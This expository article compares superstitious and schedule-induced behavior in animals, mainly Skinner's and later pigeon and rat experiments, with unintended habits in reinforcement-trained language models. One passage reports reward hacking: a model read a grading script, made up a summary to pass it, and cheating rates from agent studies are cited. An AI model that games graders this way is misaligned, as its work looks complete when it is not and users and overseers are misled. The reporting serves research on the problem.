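# Unintended Behaviors Learned from Rewards: Animal Experiments and Trained AI Systems

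## How rewards train animals and machines

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of a behavior change how often it occurs. For example, a hungry rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press the lever more often. Edward Thorndike studied this kind of learning in the 1890s by timing cats as they escaped from puzzle boxes, and from the 1930s B. F. Skinner made it a laboratory science. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses the same idea. A program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before high rewards. Developers use it to train game-playing agents, robots and the language models behind chatbots.

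Animals and machines trained with rewards can both learn behavior that nobody wanted. A pigeon may turn in circles before its food arrives, although the turning has no effect on the food, and a chatbot may repeat the same odd phrase in answer after answer. Whether the same explanation fits both depends on how the reward reached each of them.

### Schedules of reinforcement

*Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) defined a reinforcer as an event that follows a behavior and makes that behavior more likely in future. Outside the laboratory, reinforcers rarely follow every instance of a behavior. According to the foreword to the book's reprint, Skinner began studying such intermittent reinforcement because he was running out of food pellets on a Saturday afternoon. He started rewarding his rats for only one lever press a minute and was surprised to find that they pressed more.

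A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines when a reward arrives, based on time, number of responses, or both. Six simple schedules cover most of the classic experiments.

| Schedule | What brings the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of responses | Every hundredth peck brings grain |
| Variable ratio | A number of responses that varies around a mean | A slot machine pays once in 100 pulls on average |
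| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | The first peck five minutes or more after the last grain brings more |
| Variable interval | The first response after a time that varies around a mean | The first peck after a wait of three minutes on average brings grain |
| Fixed time | The clock alone | Food comes every 15 seconds, whatever the pigeon does |
| Variable time | The clock alone, at irregular moments | Food comes every 80 seconds on average, whatever the mouse does |

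Interval schedules are easy to confuse with time schedules. On a fixed-interval schedule, the bird still has to peck once after the interval ends to get the reward. Fixed-time and variable-time schedules are response-independent, meaning they deliver the reward whatever the learner does.

Even when a reward requires a response, animals often respond far more than necessary. One of Ferster and Skinner's pigeons pecked over 300 times during a five-minute fixed interval, although a single peck at the end would have earned the same grain. Ferster and Skinner noted that the schedule, an arrangement of timers, counters and relays, makes contact with the animal only at the moment of reinforcement. The food doesn't show which behavior earned it, so the animal has to try to work that out from what it was doing around the time the food came.

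### Contingency and closeness in time

Contingency is the degree to which a reward depends on a behavior. The usual measure subtracts one probability from another:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{behavior}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no behavior})$$

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a rat experiment in which the contingency changed while the chance that a press earned a pellet stayed the same. The experimenters divided each session into one-second periods and gave the first press in any period a 1-in-20 chance of a pellet. With no other source of pellets, the contingency (the chance of a pellet with a press minus the chance without one) was 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. They then added free pellets, with the same 1-in-20 chance, in every second without a press, which lowered the contingency to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. If the chance of a free pellet had been 0.08,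 the contingency would have been −0.03, and the rat would have gotten more pellets by not pressing.

Contiguity, the closeness in time between a response and a reward, differs from contingency, the dependence of the reward on the response. Contiguity can remain when contingency is removed. *Social Isolation in Adolescence Disrupts Cortical Development and Goal-Dependent Decision-Making in Adulthood* included a condition that delivered pellets at each animal's usual rate, regardless of its responses. In such an arrangement, about 7% of the pellets still arrive within two seconds of a response by chance.

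Skinner thought those chance pairings could be enough to strengthen a behavior. In a passage quoted by Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), he describes a bird that happens to be doing something when food appears. The bird tends to repeat the behavior, so it is more likely to be doing it the next time food appears. This is accidental reinforcement, in which a reward strengthens a behavior it happened to follow, though the behavior did not produce the reward.

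Animals do respond to contingency, however. The mice in *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* had learned to press a lever for food before the experimenters began delivering food at random times. After eight days the mice pressed significantly less but visited the food tray as often as before. People seem to use both contingency and timing. Participants in *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* gave higher causal ratings when the effect followed the cause 75% of the time than when it followed 50% of the time. Their ratings also fell as the delay grew, and they distinguished the two rates less well with delays of two or five seconds. People can also see a connection where none exists. In *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, every experiment had a contingency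 of zero, but participants consistently reported a positive one.

The formula is hard to apply in continuous time because it requires a count of the occasions on which the behavior did not occur, and continuous time has no natural units to count. This is why the rat experiment used one-second periods. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* recounts that Robert Rescorla declined to give any formula in his 1967 review of contingency because nobody then had one for continuous time. Language models are easier cases because their answers come in separate units. Anyone with the training records can compare how often answers earned the reward when they contained a given phrase and when they didn't.

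### How a reinforcement learning agent assigns credit

A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the current situation. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network. The agent samples an action, the environment returns a reward and a new situation, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

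The reward may come long after the action that earned it, so the agent needs a way to spread credit backwards. The standard one, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out, adds up all later rewards and shrinks each by its delay:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from time $t$, $r$ is a reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. A reward straight after the action counts in full. If each step lasts one second and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten seconds after the action counts for 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, of its full value, and a reward thirty seconds after counts for about 4%.

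The simplest policy update then nudges the network's weights $\theta$ according to how the return compares with a baseline $b$, the return the agent ordinarily gets from that situation:

$$\Delta\theta \propto (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The action $a_t$ becomes more probable in situation $s_t$ if the return exceeded the baseline, and less probable if it fell short. This update does not depend on whether the action caused the reward. On a single rollout, credit depends only on how close in time the action was to the reward, so a useless twitch two seconds before the reward is credited with 81% of it, while a useful move ten seconds before is credited with 35%.

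Over many rollouts contingency takes over. Take a reward of 0 or 1 that depends on a single choice, and a policy that produces some behavior with probability $p$. The baseline is the average of the reward rates with and without the behavior, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. Subtract it from the rate with the behavior, and the average credit comes out as

$$(1-p)\,\Delta P$$

A useless behavior has a $\Delta P$ of zero, so the pushes on it cancel out in the long run, but they may not in a short run. If $p$ has already risen close to 1 by chance, the agent rarely tries anything else and so gets little evidence that the behavior is useless. Accidental reinforcement is therefore possible in a machine, though it should be small with enough varied data.

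*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes a very similar effect in animals and people. Rewards that come without the behavior raise the value the learner attaches to the setting, so a reward that follows the behavior is less surprising and strengthens the behavior less.

Animals and machines differ in how they learn from rewards. *Information, certainty, and learning* revisits Pavlovian experiments in which pigeons learned that a lit key meant food was coming, regardless of how they responded. Across 41 groups, the delay from light to food ranged from 1 to 64 seconds, and the gap between trials from 6 to 768 seconds. Longer delays slowed learning, but not if the gaps grew in the same proportion. A fixed discount factor does not scale this way. If every interval becomes ten times longer, an action that kept 90% of its credit keeps only 35%. Rawat adds that animals bring innate knowledge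 to a task, while an agent that starts with none may need millions of trials. Most artificial systems also stop learning when training ends, because their developers freeze the policy before putting it to use.

### Preference training and GRPO

Before reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This gives the model a policy, with each token as an action and each answer as a rollout. Reinforcement learning then changes the probability of choosing each token.

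For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a reply considerate, and for such qualities developers turn to preference training. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human or AI rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score $r$, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

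$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs of answers that raters compared. Either approach can teach the model any feature that correlated with the raters' choices, including features the raters never thought about.

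Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common way to carry out the update. It came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024. The model samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the group serves as its own baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. The full method also clips the updates to limit how far a token's probability can move at once, and its original form divides by the answer's length.

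Two properties of the formula matter for unintended habits. First, a bonus that every answer receives has no effect, because it raises the mean by the same amount, and the model learns nothing from a group in which all answers score the same. Second, when the reward comes only for the finished answer, as in the example, every token in it gets the same advantage. Credit does not fade with delay, and a pointless aside in a correct solution gets as much of it as the step that solved the problem. Only comparison with other answers, over many groups, can distinguish the aside from the useful step.

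### Where unintended behavior comes from

If a language model tends to start its solutions with "Clearly" after training, it could have picked up the habit in at least three ways.

The model may have learned to open with the word because correct solutions in some early batches happened to begin with it. The update would have strengthened every token in those solutions, including the opening word. This would be accidental reinforcement, as in Skinner's account of the pigeon.

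Other unintended behaviors do increase the reward, and these are called rewarded side behaviors. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to solutions that sound confident, the contingency between "Clearly" and reward is positive. The training has then worked as the mathematics predicts, even though the trainers did not intend the result.

In the third case, the habit can arise without being rewarded. Mathematics textbooks often use "Clearly", so the model may have tended to use the word before it received any reward. Such a tendency can come from pretraining, earlier experience or, in animals, evolution. The reward schedule can have a similar effect. Some behaviors become frequent in the gaps between spaced rewards even though the schedule does not require them. Psychologists call these behaviors schedule-induced, or adjunctive.

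The finished habit looks the same in all three cases, but experiments can distinguish them. If researchers score the same solutions with and without the word, a rewarded side behavior will show up as a difference in reward. If they repeat the training with different random samples, a habit that arose by accident should often fail to recur. A disposition should already be visible in the model before reinforcement learning. The term "superstitious behavior" does not identify the cause, because it covers any behavior that develops or persists without affecting reward.

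Deliberate exploitation of a flawed reward differs from rewarded side behaviors, although the literature often groups them together. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts any high-scoring action that developers or users did not intend as specification gaming, or reward hacking, which covers both. Deliberate exploitation is narrower because the model must work out how someone will grade its current task and act on that. In one of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles and found that one of the files was empty. It opened the grading script, which checked only the format, and made up a summary in the right format.

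Such cheating is not rare. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted; 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. That instruction may well have encouraged the cheating, and the figure is not a general rate. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages over 25 ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. A model that exploits a grader should change its behavior when the description of the grader changes, whereas a model with a habit will probably keep writing "Clearly" even when nobody is grading its work.

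### What counts as a counterpart

An animal finding has a real counterpart in a trained system if three things match: the procedure (how rewards relate to behavior), the resulting behavior, and the mechanism that produces it. A resemblance in only one of these is an analogy, which may suggest a useful experiment but does not yet explain anything.

A strict definition of "mechanism" would rule out any match between animal and machine behavior, because neurons and network weights differ in so many ways. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) considers reinforcement learning the closest to operant conditioning of the machine methods he discusses, and argues for comparing learners by the form of their learning procedure instead of the hardware or wiring that carries it out. By that standard, the mechanism is whatever made the behavior more frequent: a chance pairing with reward, a reward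 given for the behavior itself, or a tendency that the reward schedule or the learner's past brought out.

A simulated robot might circle several times before reaching its charging station, much like the pigeon that turns before its food arrives. If the robot's reward function gives a small reward for every meter traveled, the circling is a rewarded side behavior and can be fixed by changing the reward function. The pigeon's turning is different because its food came on a timer, and turning never made it come sooner.

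## Pigeons fed by a clock

The example of a pigeon turning in circles before its food arrives comes from *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (Skinner, 1948). Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing. A relay held the hopper there for five seconds.

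Six of the eight birds each developed a behavior so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One turned counterclockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen the birds do any of this noticeably while they were getting used to the cage. The other two birds developed no clear behavior.

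One bird got its food only once a minute. Its ritual began as a sharp movement of the head to the left, grew into a turn of the whole body, and after many hours became a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner stood the bird on a drum that recorded each hop. The record looked like that of an ordinary pigeon on a fixed-interval schedule, with a pause of 10 to 20 seconds after eating and then rapid hopping until the food came. When he switched off the clock, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. He switched the clock on again and the hopping returned. When he restarted the clock after a second extinction, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never went back to hopping.

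### How a coincidence could become a habit

Skinner attributed the rituals to accidental reinforcement, in which food that happens to follow an action makes the bird repeat it, so the next food is more likely to follow the same action. This works only if the next food comes before too many unrewarded repetitions weaken the habit.

Skinner thought short intervals worked best because two successive meals were more likely to follow the same behavior. He wrote that a hundred photographs taken two seconds after a meal would show birds in much the same place doing much the same thing, while photographs taken after ten seconds would show them all over the cage. He found 15 seconds very effective and a minute much less so, although one bird with an established ritual kept it up at a high rate when he lengthened the interval to two minutes.

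A small model shows what the loop can and can't do. Let $p$ be the chance that the bird is turning when food arrives. If it is turning, $p$ rises by a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance left to 1. If it is doing something else, that other behavior gains, and $p$ falls by the same fraction of its value. The expected change is

$$p \cdot \alpha(1-p) \;-\; (1-p)\cdot \alpha p \;=\; 0$$

On average, then, the food makes turning neither more nor less common. But in a single bird, $p$ drifts up and down by chance and can settle only at 0 or 1, so every bird ends up with some ritual. The chance that a behavior becomes the ritual equals its share at the start. The model leaves out how behaviors weaken between meals, but it predicts that different birds should settle on different rituals and that a behavior that already dominates should usually remain dominant. Later experimenters were able to check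 both predictions.

Skinner himself saw a weakness in calling the food wholly unconnected with behavior. Pigeons tend to do a limited set of things 15 seconds after eating, so delivering food every 15 seconds in effect rewards those behaviors. According to Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, Skinner's paper omits the number of sessions, the method of identifying responses, and how close in time each response came to the food. The last omission is the most serious because Skinner's whole explanation depends on that timing.

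### What the birds did in each second

In 1971, Staddon and Simmelhag collected the missing record of what pigeons did between meals. They gave four pigeons free food on two schedules, one every 12 seconds and the other at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds. For comparison, two other pigeons had to peck a lit key to get food that became available every 12 seconds. Simmelhag watched each session of 64 meals and pressed a button to record which of 16 activities the bird was doing. They could then calculate how likely each activity was at each second after a meal.

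The birds' behavior fell into two classes. Terminal responses consistently came just before food. On the 12-second schedule they began about six to eight seconds after the last meal and usually continued until the next. Interim activities filled the earlier seconds, when no food was due, and varied more from bird to bird. They included turning, flapping, pecking at the floor, sidling along the wall, and walking about with the beak against the ceiling. Staddon and Simmelhag grouped these with the excessive drinking that rats show between food pellets. Skinner's hopping bird was clearly making a terminal response, but some of the other rituals Skinner described may have been interim activities, which are often more striking and hardly ever coincide with food.

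The birds' terminal responses closely followed the probability of food. On the irregular schedule, no interval fell between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited 14 seconds had to wait several more. At about that point, Bird 47 pecked less and briefly went back to turning.

On the 12-second schedule, all four birds ended up with pecking as their terminal response, usually at the wall around the feeder. This counts against the first prediction, since four different accidents should not all have led to pecking. Bird 49's behavior is stronger evidence against the second. According to Steele, for its first seven sessions the bird spent over 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the feeder. With 64 meals a session, food had rewarded that posture about 400 times. In the eighth session the bird abruptly abandoned the posture and began pecking the wall. It had not done this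 in any earlier session, so food could not have strengthened pecking by happening to follow it.

Two of the other three birds with free food also mostly put their heads in the feeder at first, then switched to pecking. Once a bird started pecking, it did not abandon the behavior during the 45 to 140 sessions that followed. Making food depend on a peck changed little. The two comparison birds went through a similar sequence of interim activities, and Bird 47's pattern stayed very similar when the experimenters switched it from getting free food to having to peck for it.

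Staddon and Simmelhag favored the explanation that food naturally makes a pigeon peck and that, after enough regular meals, the passage of time triggers the pecking before the food arrives, much as a bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate. They did not think this covered every case. Until the schedule changed, for example, Bird 29's terminal response was to put its head in the feeder. Their broader proposal compared learning to natural selection. An animal's species, past and situation supply a range of behaviors, and reward weeds out the unsuitable ones. On this view, the pigeons were already disposed to peck, and the food schedule brought the pecking out.

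### Birds that behaved almost alike

*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reports nine experiments in which other pigeons got food on the same kind of schedule, every 15 seconds. They mostly didn't peck, though they should have if food simply elicits pecking. The first four birds often walked away and circled after eating, then spent the rest of the interval moving along the wall that held the hopper. They bobbed their heads, swung their necks, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched it with their feet. All four birds began doing this within the first two sessions.

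The second experiment directly tested whether a dominant behavior stays dominant. Over three days, Timberlake and Lucas trained two new birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, spacing out the rewards until a peck or turn earned food about every 15 seconds. Then they gave food at the same rate regardless of what the birds did. The observer didn't know which behavior each bird had learned. Both trained behaviors were frequent at first but declined quickly, and the same bobbing and bumping at the wall replaced them. The training still had some effect, since the birds trained to turn moved around more than the others.

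Timberlake and Lucas also retested Skinner's most telling observation, that a bird developed a new ritual after extinction. Four birds went through 12 sessions without food, and by the end they stood nearly motionless for the whole session. When the food came back, the birds resumed their old wall behavior. Skinner's contrary result rests on one bird, and Timberlake and Lucas suggest that its hop and its walk may have been two forms of the same basic pattern.

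The remaining tests made food depend on what the birds did. When staying near the hopper brought food sooner, three of four birds spent a slightly smaller share of their time there, because they still walked away after each meal. When staying near the hopper cancelled the food, four new birds all went to the wall anyway. One kept doing so, two gradually did so less, and one soon switched to standing still off to the side. Cancelling food therefore had an effect, but the wall behavior was always replaced by something other birds had already done when food came regardless of behavior.

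Breed and length of training seem to explain part of why one laboratory got pecking and the other bumping. One of four White King pigeons pecked persistently, and when Timberlake and Lucas ran their usual White Carneaux birds for 50 sessions instead of 20, two of the four came to peck in about a fifth of the observations. Moving the hopper to the middle of the floor made a bigger difference. Two birds circled it with their heads toward the ground, as pigeons do when searching for scattered seed, though the other two still spent time at a wall.

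Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food brings out pieces of the pigeon's foraging behavior, and that the surroundings determine which pieces. They thought Skinner's birds seemed to have such varied superstitions because he had counted any movement that became more frequent, wherever it fell in the interval between meals. A bird that circled after meals and a bird that bobbed before them were therefore recorded as having different superstitions. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes a species comparison that supports the foraging account. Ring-necked doves given free food behaved much like pigeons, while chickens on the same schedules almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor.

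### Evidence for accidental reinforcement

Skinner stood by his claim in *Upon Further Reflection*, a late collection of essays. He wrote that he had repeated the observation many times, often in front of an audience, and that food every 20 seconds soon gives a pigeon a "food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography." Everyone agrees that the bird will do something odd, but the dispute is over whether the next bird will do something different. A lecture demonstration is weak evidence on that question, which requires several birds and a written record to settle.

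*Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans* (Ono, 1990) makes a better defense, arguing that the later experiments may not count as replications of Skinner's because they concentrate on how birds behave once they have settled down. If coincidence matters most in the first few meals, long experiments would miss its effect. Timberlake and Lucas concede that Skinner probably watched his birds early, when they may have varied more. But their own birds were already at the wall in the first two sessions, and they had the impression that individual differences shrank with time. If accidents had kept accumulating, they should have made the birds' behavior differ more.

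*Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior* (Eldridge, Pear and colleagues, 1988) reports the most careful pigeon experiment supporting Skinner's view. Two cameras tracked the heads of three pigeons 30 times a second. When food came every 15 seconds regardless of what the birds did, all three developed the wall behavior. The experimenters then rewarded the birds for raising their heads into an invisible sphere three centimeters wide near the back of the cage, a movement none of them had made before. After 13 to 40 sessions, the experimenters went back to giving food regardless of what the birds did.

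The trained movement persisted, although it should have vanished if disposition alone determined the birds' behavior. For a while the birds alternated between the two behaviors, then they combined them into a sequence. They headed toward the sphere after each meal and returned to the feeder wall before the next. Once the food stopped altogether, the sequence separated into its two parts, as a deliberately trained chain of responses does. Eldridge and colleagues proposed that food at the end of the sequence was accidentally maintaining the useless trip to the sphere at its beginning.

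The effect was consistent in only two of the three birds. In the third, the trips had almost disappeared by the eighteenth session and then partly recovered. The timing of the trips also counts somewhat against Skinner's account, since coincidence with food should favor whatever comes right before it, and the wall behavior was more common then. Eldridge and colleagues respond that a bird standing near the feeder at mealtime reached the food sooner and got more of it before the hopper dropped. In the terms used here, part of the wall behavior may be a rewarded side behavior. This can't be the whole explanation, because Timberlake and Lucas's birds went to the wall even when doing so made them lose their food.

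*Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972) describes a pigeon that Richard Herrnstein and W. H. Morse trained to peck a lit disk, with food every 11 seconds. When they then gave it food whether or not it pecked, it kept pecking at a substantial rate through 21 sessions. Accidental reinforcement seems to explain this, but Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that pecking fell to near zero in many similar experiments, and that a light shown before food can make pigeons peck even when pecking isn't rewarded.

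A recent experiment with mice avoids most of these problems by looking at single choices. In *Structured Credit Assignment in Mice*, Miller, Freeman and colleagues (2023) had 12 mice turn a wheel left or right for sweet cherry or grape drinks. For each mouse, one flavor depended on the direction it chose, and the better direction changed from time to time. The other flavor arrived with the same probability whatever the mouse did. A mouse that understood this perfectly would ignore the free flavor when choosing a direction, while a mouse that credited any recent action would treat both flavors alike. In the experiment, receiving the free flavor made the mice more likely to repeat their last choice, but less so than receiving the flavor they had earned.

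Accidental reinforcement does happen, and 12 mice over 198 sessions is decent evidence of it. But the mice did not show a ritual developing from it. The free flavor followed left and right turns equally often, so its effects would tend to cancel, and the earned flavor kept giving the mice a reason to change direction.

### An irrelevant light

An animal may also come to respond to something it sees that coincides with food only by chance. In 1957 Morse and Skinner trained a pigeon to peck an orange disk on a variable-interval schedule, which rewarded pecking with food only once every 30 minutes on average. According to Cuellar, the disk turned blue for four minutes once an hour. The blue light had nothing to do with the food, but the pecking rate came to depend on it, dropping in some cases whenever the light was on and rising in others. Morse and Skinner called these negative and positive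 superstitions, and the effect is now called sensory superstition.

The schedule left a lot of room for chance. At one reward per half hour, a four-minute blue period would contain food only about one time in eight. A bird that happened to eat during one of its first blue periods could overestimate how often food came during blue, and a bird that went through six or seven of them without food could underestimate it. Either impression could last for hours before further experience corrected it, and a bird that stopped pecking during blue would not collect the food that could correct it.

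Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons on a schedule that delivered food much more often, once a minute on average. A red light came on for 30 seconds or a minute at irregular intervals of 9 to 15 minutes. Both birds pecked faster during the light at some points in the experiment and slower at others. One bird's response was fairly stable, while the other's kept switching. Cuellar attributed the faster pecking to chance runs of food during the light. He thought the slower pecking probably began as a reaction to a new stimulus and continued because food happened to arrive while the bird was pecking slowly. Two birds are too few to establish whether chance was responsible, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez suspect that lights shown around feeding time affect pecking directly, which these experiments did not rule out.

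### Whether pigeons can tell what they caused

Skinner wrote that his birds behaved as if their actions produced the food. A pigeon could behave that way because it can't tell whether its actions produced the food, or it might be able to tell and repeat them anyway. In 1978, Peter Killeen distinguished these possibilities by testing whether pigeons could tell when they had caused a change. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe describe his procedure in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023). A pigeon pecked a lit key in the middle of a panel. Sometimes a peck turned the key off, and sometimes the apparatus turned it off regardless of what the bird did. Two side keys then lit up. Pecking the right-hand key earned food if the bird had caused the change, and pecking the left-hand key earned food if it hadn't.

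The birds answered correctly 80–90% of the time. According to an article in Inside Science, they did as well as people asked to make the same judgment. The pigeons were more likely to mistakenly answer "I did it" when their last peck had come just before the light went off. They also gave that answer more often when Killeen rewarded it more.

Killeen was drawing a distinction from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two situations apart from which answer the observer leans toward. Gomes-Ng and colleagues measured the two like this:

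$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{C_1}{E_1}\cdot\frac{C_0}{E_0}\right) \qquad \text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{C_1}{E_1}\cdot\frac{E_0}{C_0}\right)$$

Here $C$ and $E$ count correct answers and errors, the subscript 1 marks trials on which the bird caused the event, and 0 marks trials on which it did not. If a bird answers "I did it" on 80% of trials, whether or not it caused the event, its ratios of correct answers to errors are 4 and 1/4. Its accuracy is then ½ log 1, or zero, and its bias is ½ log 16, which is strongly toward "I did it". A bird that is right on 80% of both kinds of trial has good accuracy and no bias. Killeen concluded that superstition comes from bias and that pigeons can detect cause and effect quite well.

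Killeen tested pigeons' judgments with a light, whereas Skinner's pigeons received food. Gomes-Ng and colleagues tested six pigeons with three events: the light going off, three seconds of darkness, and three seconds of food. The birds judged the cause of the light going off accurately, were less accurate about darkness, and were close to chance about food. Extra training helped somewhat but not reliably. Eating may disturb the bird's memory of what came before it, or it may turn the bird away from the keys just as it is getting ready to answer. Pigeons seem worst at judging causes when the event is food, as it was in Skinner's experiment, so Killeen's result is a weaker objection to Skinner than it first appears.

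Even so, the birds showed no consistent bias toward answering "I did it." All six favored the right-hand key, perhaps because the perches made it easier to reach, but that key meant "I did it" for only three of them. In people, too, bias can change without a change in accuracy. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (2024), participants judged whether a chemical helped bacteria survive. When survival was more common overall, they said yes more often, but they were no better or worse at telling whether the chemical had an effect.

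### Students, children and patients

Skinner expected the same process to work in people, and gave the example of rituals for changing one's luck at cards. In 1987 Koichi Ono tested 20 undergraduates with three levers. Rewards came at fixed or irregular intervals averaging 30 or 60 seconds, regardless of which levers the students pulled. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, three of the 20 developed consistent superstitious behavior, whereas Skinner had reported it in six of eight pigeons.

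Wagner and Morris (1980, an early report; published in full in 1987) let 12 preschoolers play near a mechanical clown that dispensed marbles, which the children could later trade for toys. Six of the children got a marble every 15 seconds, and the other six got one every 30 seconds. This closely resembles Skinner's arrangement, although children may have their own ideas about how to get marbles from a clown.

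The best human evidence for accidental reinforcement comes from an older experiment by Charles Catania and David Cutts. Participants had one button that earned a reward every 30 seconds on average and another that never earned anything. Most pressed both. Catania and Cutts then added a delay so that a reward could no longer come right after a switch from the useless button to the useful one. The useless presses stopped, as expected if rewards arriving shortly after them had been keeping them going. Ingvarsson and Fernandez are not convinced, because changing the rules may have had effects of its own.

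Rewards that depend on nothing have produced much less superstitious behavior. Ingvarsson and Fernandez review a 2020 study by Rey and colleagues in which three of nine college students temporarily responded more when given free rewards irregularly. The effect did not return when the researchers repeated the condition with the same students. Being in a group may help a superstition last. *Behavior and illusions* (2018) reports that superstitious behavior was short-lived or declined in people tested alone, while people who joined a group that already practiced it kept it up. The group's first member was working for the experimenters.

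Therapists have unintentionally tested Skinner's idea on a larger scale. To reduce problem behavior such as self-injury, they often provide attention, treats or breaks on a timed schedule, regardless of what the patient does. If coincidence readily created rituals, these treatments should often produce them or maintain the original problem. Ingvarsson and Fernandez know of no applied study in which a patient developed a superstitious ritual this way. They found that the treatments generally work and rarely maintain the original problem by accident. However, therapists record only a few behaviors, so they could easily miss a harmless new habit.

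### A cheap mistake

Even an occasional superstition needs some explanation, since it would seem that evolution ought to remove a habit of acting on false connections. Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko argued in 2009 that it often shouldn't. Inside Science retells their comparison with a wager, in which a mouse hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it is a cat. Suppose the rustle means a cat with probability $p$, running away saves the mouse $b$ if there is one, and running costs $c$ every time. Then running is the better policy whenever

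$$p\,b > c$$

If being caught is 100 times as bad as a wasted run, the mouse should run whenever the chance of a cat is above 1%. Just above that threshold, about 99 in 100 runs will be wasted. Such errors should be most common where a connection is real but weak, because strong connections rarely mislead and very weak ones aren't worth acting on. Foster and Kokko also considered an animal that can't easily tell two signals apart. A mouse that confuses wind in the leaves with a cat in the grass may do best to run from both, even though the wind is never a sign of a cat.

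For a caged pigeon, the consequences of the two mistakes are even more unequal. Turning in a circle uses a little energy during 15 seconds when there isn't much else to do, but a hungry bird that overlooked a real way of getting food would lose a great deal. Gomes-Ng and colleagues consider their results somewhat inconsistent with the idea that animals evolved to assume they are the cause, because their pigeons didn't generally favor the "I did it" answer. But in their experiment both kinds of mistake led to the same few seconds of darkness, and both correct answers were rewarded equally, so a learner that weighs the consequences would have had no reason to favor either answer. Killeen's pigeons, which could earn more by choosing "I did it", chose it more often.

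## Rats that drink too much between food pellets

Psychologists discovered the best-studied schedule-induced behavior, excessive drinking, by accident. John Falk, who worked in Harvard's nutrition department, wanted to know whether damage to one part of the brain would make rats press a lever more for food. He put a water bottle in the cage and trained hungry rats on a variable-interval schedule, on which a press earned a 45-milligram pellet about once a minute, with waits from a few seconds to two minutes. As Ramsden recounts in *Making Animals Alcoholic* (2015), Falk noticed, before operating on any of the rats, that they drank after every pellet. In three hours they drank half their body weight in water, and Falk was sure the spout was leaking.

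Falk published the finding in 1961 and called it schedule-induced polydipsia (excessive thirst), though most researchers now call it schedule-induced drinking. Thirst is a poor explanation, because the rats were short of food but not water, and they received only about eight grams of pellets in three hours. Hungry rats also normally drink less. Falk called the behavior absurd because an underfed animal was using energy to warm cold water that it then excreted, and was dangerously diluting its blood. The schedule did not require drinking and apparently did not reward it, so it is tempting to compare the behavior to language models' answers growing longer during training.

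The heavy drinking also depended on the feeding schedule. David Lester, an alcohol researcher, replaced the water with a 5.6% alcohol solution and kept a rat drunk or nearly drunk for about 65 hours, which nobody had managed before without force-feeding or injections. But when researchers returned rats trained this way to their home cages, the rats soon stopped drinking heavily.

### What the drinking depends on

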